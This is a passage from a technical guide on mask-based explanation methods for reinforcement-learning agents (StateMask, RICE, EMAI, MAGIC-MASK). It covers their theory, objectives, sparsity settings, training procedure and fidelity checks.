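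### How much of the guarantee survives

Cheng and colleagues claim that their training shrinks the return gap monotonically, both in theory and in experiments. The theorem is sound, but the algorithm departs from it in several places.

The interval is empty when the masked agent's return already exceeds the target agent's. With a target of 1.0 and an old return of 1.2, it would have to run from 1.2 up to 0.8. The squared inequality still holds for every return from 0.8 to 1.2, but deriving that range means dividing by a negative number, and the theorem covers only updates that raise the return. The proof therefore doesn't cover overshooting, which was the reason for rejecting the simple method. When the agent overshoots, the algorithm depends on $\lambda$, which in effect reverses the direction of the update after a delay. The delay should stop the update from reversing at every small fluctuation,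 but the return can still swing because it keeps falling until $\lambda$ is back below 1.

Limiting the average divergence instead of the maximum also weakens the theorem. Suppose a mask policy changes its keep probability from 0.9 to 0.1 in one state out of a thousand equally common ones. The divergence in that state is about 1.8, but the average is only 0.0018, so a limit of 0.01 on the average would allow the change. In Pong, that could be the state in which the ball reaches the paddle. Schulman and colleagues call the average a heuristic approximation, though it performed about as well as the maximum in their experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that limiting the average still bounds how much the return can fall in one update, with a bound that depends on $\delta$. However, this bound allows the return to fall, and StateMask needs a guarantee that it will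 not.

Clipping's guarantees are less clear. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping defines no formal trust region, but that another framework, mirror learning, still supports improvement and convergence. According to *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), the guarantee of improvement depends on a different distance, total variation, which stays bounded as long as the probability ratios do. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio too far but doesn't prevent the ratio from moving too far. Both arguments also concern a policy whose return should rise, whereas here the return gap needs an upper limit as well.

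Two smaller steps in the derivation do not hold either. Without the discarded error term, raising the prediction $L$ does not guarantee a higher true return, but the supplement to StateMask infers that it does. The supplement also wrongly treats the sparsity pressure as harmless to the guarantee, because if sparsity forces a mask policy with no return gap to replace actions that matter, the gap has to grow.

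The evidence for the algorithm is therefore empirical. Cheng and colleagues report that in all ten games they tried, the gap fell steadily until training converged. The final gap averaged 5.17 per cent of the target agent's return, ranging from zero in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, to 14.98 per cent in the card game DouDizhu. These results are good for most of the games, but someone training a mask for a new agent should plot the gap during training rather than assume it will shrink.

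Maliha and Hougen also start from matching, but they compare returns episode by episode and minimise the expected absolute difference. This is stricter, because a win in one episode cannot make up for a loss in another. However, it requires the two agents to play under the same random conditions. Otherwise, an agent that wins nine games in ten will differ from an independent copy of itself in 18 per cent of paired games, even with no mask.

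They then replace this objective with one that pulls the mask's average output towards 0.5, arguing that discrete choices cannot be differentiated. The new objective does not include the return. A mask that outputs 0.5 everywhere satisfies it perfectly, and under their rule that mask replaces every action. Their algorithm adds a term for preserving the reward, which is the only link between the mask and the return. The new objective also seems unnecessary, since PPO differentiates the probabilities of the mask's outputs and can learn from discrete choices directly.

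### Maximising the return

RICE avoids most of this machinery by adding an assumption about the target agent. In every state, a random action must be no better on average than what the agent does there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim u}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } s.$$

Cheng and colleagues prove that the masked agent's return then cannot exceed the target agent's, so the return gap is $\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)$. Since $\eta(\pi)$ is constant, minimising the gap is the same as maximising $\eta(\bar\pi)$.

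The proof starts from the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It expresses the difference between two policies' returns through the advantages of one of them:

$$\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\bar\pi}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

Here $d^{\bar\pi}$ is the distribution of states that the masked agent visits, with later visits discounted. Without discounting, the right-hand side is the sum of the advantages along an episode. In the three-decision example, replacing the first two actions gives advantages of 0 and −0.1, and the return does fall by 0.1.

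In the masked agent's mixture of kept and replaced actions, the kept ones have an average advantage of zero by definition, so only the replaced ones remain:

$$\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\bar\pi}}\left[\tilde\pi(1 \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim u}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]\right].$$

The probability $\tilde\pi(1 \mid s)$ cannot be negative, and by assumption the average advantage cannot be positive, so the difference is at most zero.

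RICE states the lemma correctly but then averages over the states that the *target agent* visits. Its conclusion still holds, because a quantity that is never positive in any state can't have a positive average, but the size of the difference is wrong. For the agent with two tries and a mask that replaces both, the printed formula gives a loss of 0, while the correct loss is 1. In general, the printed formula is the local prediction $L$ for a mask policy that has so far kept every action. It shouldn't be used to estimate the return gap from recordings of the target agent.

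Under this assumption, RICE can train the mask policy with ordinary PPO, adding only the sparsity bonus to the reward. It needs no estimate of the target agent's return and no $\lambda$. With the same number of training samples, RICE took 16.8 per cent less time to train on average than StateMask across eight applications.

The assumption covers every state separately. Cheng and colleagues justify it by arguing that a trained policy should perform much better than a random one, but that is true of the policy as a whole. An agent can win nearly all its games and still do worse than random in one rare position. The assumption also covers states that the agent never reaches by itself but that the masked agent's random actions may lead to, and the agent may have had little or no training in them.

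An optimal agent always satisfies the assumption, since no action is better than its own. Excluding the agent's own action from the random draw doesn't affect whether the assumption holds. With $n$ possible actions, it multiplies the average advantage by $n/(n-1)$, which changes its size but not its sign.

### An agent that errs

In another constructed example, the agent faces the same three decisions as before, where the right actions earn 0, 0.1 and 1.0. This time it makes a mistake at the third, so its return is 0.1. Because only two actions are available, replacing its third action always gives the right one, which has an advantage of +1.0. This violates RICE's assumption.

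A mask policy trained to match the agent's return, with some sparsity pressure, replaces only the first action. The return stays at 0.1, and the policy marks the second and third decisions as critical. Replacing the third action would raise the return to 1.1, a difference of 1.0.

With a bonus of 0.05 per replaced step, a mask policy trained to maximise the return does best by replacing the first and third actions and keeping the second. This earns a return of 1.1, plus 0.1 in bonuses. The policy therefore marks only the second decision, which was worth 0.1, as critical, and treats the mistake that lowered the agent's return by 1.0 as unimportant.

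Maximising hides only the mistakes that do worse than a random action. Suppose there are ten actions. One leads to a return of 1, the agent's choice leads to 0.5, and the other eight lead to 0. This choice is a mistake, but replacing it with a random one of the other nine yields only 0.11 on average, so the maximising mask keeps it.

In RICE, this follows because Cheng and colleagues, when analysing their retraining method, assume that a state's importance increases with $Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus the average value of the available actions. If the agent's action is worse than average, this difference is negative and the state ranks at the bottom. Matching measures only whether replacing the action would change the return, in either direction. It therefore identifies the state where the agent made a mistake, but the importance score does not show whether the action was good or bad. To find out, one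 can replace the action in a number of episodes and see whether the return goes up or down.

### Errors that cancel out

Matching can also miss decisions that matter, because the gains and losses from replacing actions can cancel out. Suppose the agent takes the right action at the first three decisions but the wrong one at a new fourth decision, where the right action earns 1.0 and the wrong one earns nothing. Its return is 1.1. Replacing the third action loses 1.0 and replacing the fourth gains 1.0, so replacing both leaves the return unchanged.

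The matching mask can reach a gap of zero by replacing either the first action alone or the first, third and fourth. The sparsity pressure favours the second option, which marks only the decision worth 0.1 as critical. The mask then misses the two decisions that mattered most, even though its return gap and mask ratio both look excellent.

This table compares the two objectives on both agents, with a bonus of 0.05 per replaced step for maximising and 1 again meaning "replace".

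| Agent | Its return | Objective | Outputs | Return of the masked agent | Decisions marked critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at the third of three decisions | 0.1 | Match | 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | Second, third |
| Errs at the third of three decisions | 0.1 | Maximise | 1, 0, 1 | 1.1 | Second |
| Errs at the fourth of four decisions | 1.1 | Match | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1.1 | Second |
| Errs at the fourth of four decisions | 1.1 | Maximise | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2.1 | Second, third |

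For the agent with four decisions, maximising the return identifies the good decision at step three but hides the mistake at step four, and matching the return does not identify both either.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss states in the same episode whose effects offset each other, and leave a remedy to future work. Effects can also offset each other across episodes, because the return gap compares averages over many episodes. For example, an agent might always win from one starting position and always lose from another, equally common one. If random actions reverse both results, a mask can replace every action and still match the agent's average return.

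Comparing returns episode by episode, as Maliha and Hougen's original objective does, would reveal the problem in the example with two starting positions, but not in the four-decision example, where the episode's return stays the same. Replacing one action at a time does reveal it there, because the return falls by 1.0 when only the third action is replaced and rises by 1.0 when only the fourth is. The simple scores from the previous section are therefore a useful check on a matching mask, even for agents whose actions interact.

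If an agent never acts worse than random, replacing its actions with random ones cannot raise its return, so there are no gains to offset losses from other replacements. Both blind spots come from states that violate RICE's assumption.

### StateMask's own comparison

The StateMask paper tests maximising on deliberately weak agents. Its PPOMask variant uses PPO to maximise the masked agent's return, with a sparsity term. For Pong and the board games Connect 4 and Breakthrough, Cheng and colleagues took agents from halfway through training. For Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out between two simulated humanoids, they used the weakest of three ready-made kickers.

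The errors below are return gaps as a percentage of the weak agent's return, measured over 500 episodes and averaged over three repetitions. The returns are discounted.

| Game | Return of the original agent | Return of the weak agent | Error with StateMask | Error with PPOMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 0.09 | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
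| Breakthrough | 0.98 | −0.39 | 12.89% | 28.57% |

Matching was closer in all four games. The differences were small in absolute terms except in Breakthrough, where the gap was about 0.11 with PPOMask and 0.05 with StateMask. Breakthrough also had by far the weakest agent, which lost more often than it won. The half-trained Pong agent was nearly as good as the finished one and would have made few mistakes for the mask to hide. The erring-agent example would predict this pattern, but four games are too few to establish it.

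Cheng and colleagues say that PPOMask's errors arose because its masked agents played better than the originals. PPOMask also had lower fidelity scores, which measure how much the return changes when the steps ranked most important are randomised. They explain that PPOMask may replace the actions that made the agent lose. They did not test PPOMask on well-trained agents, where in theory it should do about as well as StateMask.

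### Why RICE found little difference

A year later, RICE, by a largely overlapping group of authors, applied a similar design to agents that needed improvement. Masks trained by maximising the agent's return had fidelity scores comparable to StateMask's in all eight applications, including simulated robots, autonomous driving and network defence. This held even though maximising seems at first to be the wrong choice for such agents. Both kinds of mask scored higher than picking steps at random.

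Differences between the agents may explain part of the contrast. RICE is meant for agents that have stopped improving, whereas three of the four in the PPOMask test were halfway through training. An agent stuck at a decent level can make many mistakes that are still better than a random action. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, retraining with RICE raised the return by only about 3 per cent, so there were probably few mistakes for a maximising mask to replace. Random joint torques are also likely to make the robot fall.

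The driving agent had more room to improve, and its return rose from 10.3 to 17.0. In one of its failed episodes, the maximising mask marked as critical the lane change that led to a collision. This is consistent with the theory, since random steering there could well have been worse than changing lanes.

A mask can get a good fidelity score by finding one important stretch and still miss a mistake elsewhere, because the score tests only the steps that the mask ranks highest. In the four-decision example, randomising the third decision changes the return by 1.0 whether or not the mask also identifies the fourth. Comparable fidelity is therefore good evidence that the masks pick similarly influential steps, but weak evidence that maximising finds the agent's worst mistakes.

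### Which objective to use

Maximising is the better choice for an agent that already performs close to the best expected of it, because it is easier to implement, trains faster, and there is little reason to expect matching to produce a different mask. Matching is safer for an agent that is half-trained, or that fails often and has to be debugged, as long as someone also checks individual steps for effects that cancel out.

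If it isn't clear which kind of agent one has, maximising can serve as a test. After training the mask, one can run the target agent and the masked agent for several hundred episodes each. If the masked agent's return is higher by more than chance would explain, RICE's assumption must be false for this agent, and at least one of the replaced actions was worse than random. Similar returns don't show that the assumption is true, because the masked agent could gain 0.2 by replacing mistakes and lose 0.2 because the sparsity pressure makes it replace good actions.

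When the test does show a higher return, it is worth training a second mask by matching and comparing the two. A state that the matching mask keeps and the maximising mask replaces, like the third decision of the erring agent, is a likely place for a serious mistake. Several masks can be equally good, so the mistake is confirmed only if replacing the agent's action in that state raises the return.

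## Setting the sparsity pressure and running the training

If the mask policy never replaces an action, there is no return gap, so only the sparsity pressure trains it to replace any. The strength of that pressure determines how much an action must contribute to the return before its state counts as critical.

### A quota or a price

StateMask's minimum on the mask policy's average output works like a quota. With a minimum of $c = 0.8$, the mask has to replace at least 80 per cent of the agent's actions. RICE sets a price instead. Each replaced step adds a bonus $\alpha$ to the reward that the mask policy learns from:

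$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, m_t.$$

In the three-decision example, replacing the agent's actions lowers the reward by 0, 0.1 and 1.0. A quota of two thirds leads to replacing the first two actions, and would still do so if every reward were a hundred times larger. A bonus would have to grow a hundredfold to have the same effect. But if all of an agent's actions matter, a quota still requires harmful replacements, while a small bonus would not lead to any.

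In practice, StateMask also replaces the constraint with a weighted term, $w\,\tilde\pi(1 \mid s_t)$, in the training objective. Cheng and colleagues pick $w$ from five values: 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The quota $c$ no longer appears in the algorithm, so training doesn't enforce a particular mask ratio. Someone who needs a fixed ratio could adjust $w$ during training, raising it when the ratio is below $c$ and lowering it, though never below zero, when the ratio is above $c$.

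### The threshold that the bonus implies

Take one state $s$ and hold the mask policy's later behaviour fixed. Write $\bar V(s')$ for what the masked agent can expect from the next state onwards, future bonuses included. Before counting the bonus for this step, replacing the agent's action loses

$$\ell(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \bar V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim u}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \bar V(s')\right].$$

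Replacing the action also earns $\alpha$ immediately, so the mask policy should replace it when $\alpha > \ell(s)$ and keep it when $\alpha < \ell(s)$.

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the mask in the three-decision example replaces only the first action. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it replaces the first and second, and with $\alpha = 2$ it replaces all three and marks no state as critical. A state is therefore critical if replacing its action with a random one loses at least the bonus $\alpha$ in expected reward.

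The rule gives a yes-or-no answer, so a perfectly trained RICE mask would have importance scores of 0 or 1 everywhere except at exact ties. Scores in between come from unfinished training or from a network that cannot tell similar states apart, so a score of 0.9 does not mean twice the loss of a score of 0.45. To find out how large the losses are, one can train several masks with increasing values of $\alpha$ and note the value at which the mask starts replacing the action in each state. In the example, this happens at any positive bonus for the first decision, above 0.1 for the second and above 1.0 for the third. Where actions interact, these values also depend on which other actions the mask replaces.

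StateMask's $w$ leads to the same comparison as long as $\lambda$ is below 1, but $w$ is not part of the return, so it rewards the replacement at the current step without accounting for how many later actions the mask will be able to replace. Its scale can also shift, because many implementations of PPO divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, and $w$ is then measured in standard deviations instead of units of reward.

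### Side effects of a bonus inside the return

RICE's bonus is part of the return, so a longer episode can accumulate more of it. In Pong with $\alpha = 0.01$ and no discounting, extending a rally by 100 replaced steps adds as much to the return as winning the point. A mask could then learn to prolong rallies instead of preserving the agent's play.

This was probably a minor problem in RICE's experiments. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, always runs for 1,000 steps, and the network-defence task runs for a fixed 30, 50 or 100 steps. In malware mutation, where the agent modifies a malicious file until a detector misses it, an episode can end early, but it lasts at most ten steps and the reward for success is 10. The bonus matters more in games with one small reward at the end and no time limit.

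Discounting alone can make early decisions look unimportant in a long game with a single final reward. The mask policy receives the bonus for replacing an action immediately, but the resulting loss may come much later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point lost 460 steps later is a discounted loss of only 0.0098, so a mask with $\alpha = 0.01$ replaces the action even if doing so is certain to lose that point.

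### Choosing a value

A successfully trained mask must do at least as well, bonuses included, as one that never replaces anything. The return it gives up therefore cannot exceed the bonuses it collects:

$$\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) \le \alpha N,$$

where $N$ is the expected number of replaced steps, discounted if the return is. This gives a starting value. For an agent that earns 1 in episodes of 200 steps, $\alpha = 0.05/200 = 0.00025$ limits the loss to 5 per cent. The limit is cautious, because it allows for every replaced step costing almost as much as it pays. If the mask ratio turns out to be too low, one can raise $\alpha$ and check the return again.

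The bonus $\alpha$ can also be too small. The mask policy learns from returns that vary from episode to episode, and if $\alpha$ is tiny compared with that variation, it may have no detectable effect on training.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $N$ is at most 100. A bonus of 0.0001 can then lower the discounted return by at most 0.01, while a bonus of 0.01 can lower it by up to 1, the whole value of a point in Pong. RICE's table of hyperparameters lists $\alpha = 0.0001$ for all eight applications, but the text beside the table gives 0.01 for all of them. Anyone reproducing the results should check the released code, and anyone using the method on a new task should scale $\alpha$ to that task's rewards.

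### Which random action

The threshold for $\alpha$ depends on the loss from a replacement action, so it also depends on how that action is drawn. StateMask excludes the agent's own choice from the draw, while RICE's proof includes it, which halves the losses in the three-decision example to 0, 0.05 and 0.5.

| Bonus $\alpha$ | Replaced if the draw excludes the agent's action | Replaced if the draw includes it |
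|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First | First |
| 0.07 | First | First, second |
| 0.2 | First, second | First, second |
| 2 | All three | All three |

At $\alpha = 0.07$ the second decision is critical under StateMask's rule and unimportant under the other. The two rules differ by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions. This factor is 2 for CartPole, 1.2 for Pong's six action codes and about 1.006 for the 165 actions in StateMask's version of StarCraft II. Anyone who reuses a value of $\alpha$ in another implementation should correct for this factor if the agent has only a few actions.

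For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws a random value from the range the environment allows, for example between −1 and 1. The draw almost never equals the agent's own action, so excluding that action makes no practical difference. But the draw may be much more violent than anything the agent would do. The humanoids in StateMask have 17 torques each, and drawing all 17 at random could knock a walking robot over in many states where a small error would be harmless. Adding a small random deviation to the agent's own action would test the effect of small errors instead.

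Replacement actions also have to be legal, since an illegal move has no defined result. Maliha and Hougen draw only from legal actions, and for driving they also exclude manoeuvres that would cause a collision. Excluding these makes the replacements safer than real mistakes, so a state in which one wrong turn of the wheel causes a crash may look unimportant. When only one move is legal, as in Connect 4 with a single column still open, StateMask's rule has nothing to draw from. The sensible solution is to keep the move and leave the state out of the ranking.

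### Training without any pressure

Five of the ten games in StateMask's table of settings have $w = 0$, which means no sparsity pressure at all.

| Game | $w$ | Mask network | Learning rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | Fully connected, 2 layers | 0.001 | 800 |
| Pendulum | 0 | Fully connected, 2 layers | 0.001 | 800 |
| Pong | 0.0001 | Convolutional | 0.00001 | 20,000 |
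| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.00001 | Fully connected, 2 layers | 0.01 | 20,000 |
| Connect 4 | 0.001 | Residual | 0.001 | 400,000 |
| DouDizhu | 0.001 | Fully connected, 10 layers | 0.0003 | 800,000 |
| Breakthrough | 0.001 | Fully connected, 10 layers | 0.001 | 2 million |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0 | Fully connected, 2 layers | 0.0003 | 20 million |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0 | Recurrent | 0.0003 | 20 million |
| StarCraft II | 0 | Fully connected, 3 layers | 0.000001 | 80 million |

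Masks trained with $w = 0$ can rank states even though never replacing an action would be a perfect solution, probably because training starts from a mask that replaces many actions and corrects only the replacements that lower the return. Suppose a new mask keeps each action in the three-decision example with probability 0.5. Replacing the third action lowers the return a lot, so training quickly raises its keep probability towards 1. The second action's keep probability rises more slowly. Replacing the first action has no effect on the return, so its keep probability stays near 0.5. The scores end up near 0.5, 1 and 1, which separates the first decision from the other two.

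But that 0.5 is left over from the start of training, and a different starting point would leave a different number. In a real network, updates for critical states also change the output for similar harmless states. With $w = 0$, the mask ratio is therefore a poor measure of how many of the agent's actions matter, and scores for harmless states may change from one run to the next. Even a small positive $w$ removes the ambiguity in principle, because training then favors replacing harmless actions.

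### How sensitive the results are

Cheng and colleagues trained masks with all five values of $w$ in Pong and in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. The fidelity scores changed little, and adding the sparsity term raised the mask ratio. They conclude that StateMask is insensitive to the choice of hyperparameter.

This holds for the order of the most important states, and the fidelity score uses only that order (in these tests, the top 10 to 40 per cent of steps). In the three-decision example, the scores are 0.5, 1 and 1 without pressure and 0, 1 and 1 with a little pressure, so the same decisions come out on top. But a claim such as "only 20 per cent of the states are critical" relies on the mask ratio, which does depend on $w$.

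For RICE, Cheng and colleagues tested $\alpha$ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and again found similar fidelity scores. In some applications, all three values may have been too small to make a difference. The HalfCheetah agent earned about 2,024 in 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 per step, so even the largest bonus was about half a per cent of the average reward. The test shows that a weak bonus has little effect on the ranking, but a bonus large enough to compete with the reward could still change it.

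### A training run from start to finish

For a mask that matches the agent's return, StateMask's procedure runs as follows:

1. Let the target agent play 500 episodes on its own and average the discounted returns. This is the estimate of $\eta(\pi)$, which stays fixed from here on.
2. Let the masked agent play for a set number of steps. At each step, record the state, the mask's output, the reward and the next state.
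3. Estimate the advantage of each mask output.
4. Update the mask policy with the clipped objective and the sparsity term.
5. Estimate the masked agent's return from the same recorded steps, and update $\lambda$.
6. Return to step 2 until the return gap and the mask ratio stop changing.

RICE needs only steps 2 to 4, with the bonus added to the recorded reward and no separate sparsity term.

The estimate in step 1 limits how precisely the mask can match the agent. If an agent wins nine games in ten, its win rate over 500 episodes has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The mask trains towards a target that may be off by that much, so a return gap of 1 per cent could be noise. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

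For step 3, a second network learns $V(s)$, the masked agent's expected return from each state. The surprise at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive if things went better than expected. The estimated advantage adds up the surprises from step $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor of $0.99 \times 0.95$ at each step:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\zeta)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\zeta)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \gamma = 0.99,\ \zeta = 0.95.$$

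The weight falls by half after about eleven steps and is close to zero after 150. If a random action early in a Pong rally leads to a lost point 150 steps later, the mask network can learn this only if $V$ drops soon after the action. A poorly trained value network can therefore make early mistakes look harmless, even if the mask network is large enough.

In step 4, the sparsity term uses the probability that the mask outputs 1, because this probability changes smoothly with the network's weights. The mask's output is a random draw of 0 or 1, and gradients cannot pass through the draw.

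The mask network usually has an architecture that researchers would choose for an agent in the same game. Cheng and colleagues use a convolutional network for Pong's images and a residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections, for the Connect 4 board. The value network has the same architecture but separate weights. The mask network has two outputs, one for keeping the agent's action and one for replacing it with a random one, while the value network has a single output.

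### Time and computing power

The training steps in StateMask's table range from 800, for CartPole, to 80 million. A good CartPole agent balances the pole for 500 steps, so 800 game steps would be fewer than two full episodes. That seems too few, and the figure may count something else, such as network updates. Estimating the target agent's return beforehand took about 250,000 game steps, over 300 times as many as training the mask if the 800 are also game steps. Either way, 800 is not a safe choice for a new task, and watching the return gap and the mask ratio is a better way to decide when to stop.

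RICE's timings are more useful for planning. Cheng and colleagues trained masks with both methods on the same number of samples.

| Application | Samples | StateMask | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 300,000 | 26 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Hopper | 300,000 | 4.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Malware mutation | 32,349 | 14.1 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Network defence | 10 million | 22.1 hours | 18.2 hours |
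| Autonomous driving | 2.4 million | 30.5 hours | 24.7 hours |

RICE cut training time by 16.8 per cent on average, and by 12 to 19 per cent across the eight applications. Time per sample varied far more between tasks. With RICE, one sample took over a second in malware mutation and about four thousandths of a second in HalfCheetah. A faster simulator will therefore usually save more time than a change of objective.

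### Turn-based games

In Connect 4, the agent and its opponent take turns, so the mask policy acts only on the agent's moves. If the game ends on the opponent's move, the reward recorded for the agent's last move doesn't include the result. Cheng and colleagues therefore overwrite the agent's final reward with the game's result.

Without this correction, a Connect 4 game that the agent loses on the opponent's move would count as 0, the same as a draw, instead of −1. If the agent has to block a row of three to reach a draw, a random move there loses the game, but the recorded return is 0 either way, so the mask would learn that blocking doesn't matter. Winning moves would still stand out, because the agent makes them itself. If a mask highlights attacks and ignores defence, this reward error may be the cause.

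### Agents that work in a team

Training a separate mask for each agent, as StateMask does, is enough to explain one player, but it can mislead when teammates can stand in for each other. Suppose either of two defenders can stop a shot alone. If only one acts at random, the other still stops the ball, so each mask learns to replace its own defender's actions with random ones. The two masks therefore mark both defenders as unimportant, even though the team concedes a goal if both act at random. The same problem arose in the example of the agent with two tries, with two moments instead of two players.

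Chen and colleagues' method, EMAI, trains all the masking policies together. The target agents stay fixed, as in StateMask. Each agent has its own masking policy, which receives only that agent's observation and decides whether to replace its action. During training, a central network combines the values of these decisions into one value for the team. The network's weights cannot be negative, so raising the value of one agent's decision never lowers the team's value. Each masking policy can therefore choose its own highest-valued decision without searching every combination, of which there would be about 134 million at each step with 27 agents.

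EMAI's sparsity pressure is a bonus $\beta$ for every agent replaced at a step, like RICE's $\alpha$. Its training loss also has a term that pulls the masked team's return towards the original team's, estimated over 500 episodes as in StateMask. The printed formula for that term adds up the team's predicted value at every step, although each prediction already covers all later rewards. In a ten-step episode with a single reward of 1 at the end and no discounting, the sum would be about 10, while the original return is 1. An implementation should probably compare the original return with the predicted value at the first step only, after subtracting all expected bonuses.

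Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At every step they randomised the action of the agent each method ranked highest, then divided the change in reward by the change when the agent was picked at random. A ratio of 1 therefore means the method did no better than chance. EMAI had the highest ratio in all seven tasks, 11 to 118 per cent above the other methods. In the largest task, a battle of 27 units against 30, the other methods had ratios close to 1 or below, including the one that used a separate StateMask for each agent.

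The comparison is somewhat unfair to StateMask, because each of its masks is trained to compare moments for one agent, not agents at one moment. A score of 0.7 from one mask and 0.6 from another need not mean that the first agent matters more, particularly if the harmless states have kept arbitrary scores. Still, someone explaining a team usually wants to compare its agents, as this test does, and joint training is better for that.

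Besides changing the number of masks, Maliha and Hougen keep training the agents' own policies while the masks train, so MAGIC-MASK has no fixed target agent to explain. Every 50 steps, the system also sends out the highest-ranked states from a common store of states the agents have found, and each agent then avoids taking more random actions in similar states. The paper is inconsistent about which states go into the store. In the algorithm, they are the states where the mask replaced the action, but in the appendix, they are those where the mask's output was high and the agent kept its action.

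The term that pulls the average output towards 0.5 barely controls the mask ratio. A mask that outputs 0.51 everywhere is as close to the target as one that outputs 0.49 everywhere, but the first replaces no actions and the second replaces all of them. Maliha and Hougen tried targets from 0.3 to 0.7 and got the best results at 0.5 in all four environments, but they also changed the threshold for replacing an action each time, so we can't tell from this test which change made the difference.

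Each MAGIC-MASK agent trained for 10 million steps, which took ten to fourteen hours on one graphics processor, and the largest teams had four agents. When agents did not share states, the final reward fell from 40.2 to 32.1 in Connect 4 and from 22.5 to 21.3 in Pong. These numbers are hard to interpret, because a standard game of Atari Pong ends at 21 points, so its return cannot be 22.5. The method may help people who are training a new team, but if a team is already trained, the method explains different agents from the ones in that team.

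### When training goes wrong

Most failures show up in the mask ratio, the return or the episode length, so it helps to plot all three during training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ratio near 0 | The pressure is below the loss in almost every state | Raise $\alpha$ or $w$ tenfold; if the return then collapses, most of the agent's actions may really matter |
| Mask ratio near 1, return much lower | The pressure outweighs the reward | Lower $\alpha$ until $\alpha N$ is within the loss you can accept |
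| Mask ratio near 1, return unchanged | The replacements never reach the game, or the agent's actions have little effect on the reward | Run a fully random agent; if it earns as much as the target agent, the reward is the problem, otherwise look for a bug |
| Many scores near 0.5, or different scores in each run | Little or no pressure, so harmless states keep their starting values | Use a small positive $\alpha$ or $w$, train longer and compare several runs |
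| Masked episodes last longer than the agent's own | The bonus pays for extra steps | Lower $\alpha$, or use StateMask's $w$, which is outside the return |
| Early steps never critical in long episodes | Discounting shrinks late losses, or the value network is inaccurate | Raise $\gamma$, lower $\alpha$ or train the value network for longer |
| Return keeps swinging around the target (matching only) | Updates are too large, or each uses too few episodes | Lower the learning rate and collect more episodes per update |
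| Defensive moves never critical in a turn-based game | Losses on the opponent's move count as 0 | Overwrite the agent's last reward with the result of the game |
| No member of a team appears to matter | Separate masks rely on the other agents to make up for errors | Train the masks together |

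## Checking that the mask is faithful to the agent

A training run can avoid every failure in that table and still produce a mask that ranks the wrong states highest. Two checks catch most of these masks. The first replaces the actions the mask marks as unimportant and tests whether the return stays about the same. The second replaces the actions it marks as most important and measures how much the return changes. A mask that fails the first check is useless, but a sound mask can occasionally fail the second.

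### How well the return holds up

For each of StateMask's ten games, Cheng and colleagues ran the target agent and the masked agent for 500 episodes each and repeated this three times. They divided the return gap by the size of the target agent's return:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|}{|\eta(\pi)|}.$$

| Game | Target agent's discounted return | Relative error | Sparsity pressure in training |
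|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% | No |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% | No |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% | Yes |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% | Yes |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% | No |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% | No |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% | Yes |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% | No |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% | Yes |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% | Yes |

The mean error across the games is 5.17 per cent, which means little on its own because a mask that never replaces an action has an error of zero. In CartPole, an episode in which the pole stays up for all 500 steps has a discounted return of 99.34, so both the original agent and the masked agent balanced the pole practically every time. This may be because CartPole tolerates many random pushes, or because the mask, which was trained without any sparsity pressure, replaced hardly any actions.

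The mask ratio would settle this, but the StateMask supplement plots it only for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass. For the other eight games, readers can't tell how many of the agent's actions were replaced with random ones. The five games with sparsity pressure had an average error of 7.1 per cent, against 3.3 per cent for the five without. One would expect this if the pressure raised the mask ratio but somewhat reduced the agent's return, although the games differ in many other ways.

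A useful control is a mask that replaces the same share of steps, chosen at random. In the three-decision example, a trained mask that replaces only the first decision loses no return. Replacing one decision chosen at random loses 0, 0.1 or 1.0, an average of 0.37. If the random mask preserves the return about as well as the trained one, either the agent's actions hardly affect the return or the trained mask has learned very little.

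### What to divide the gap by

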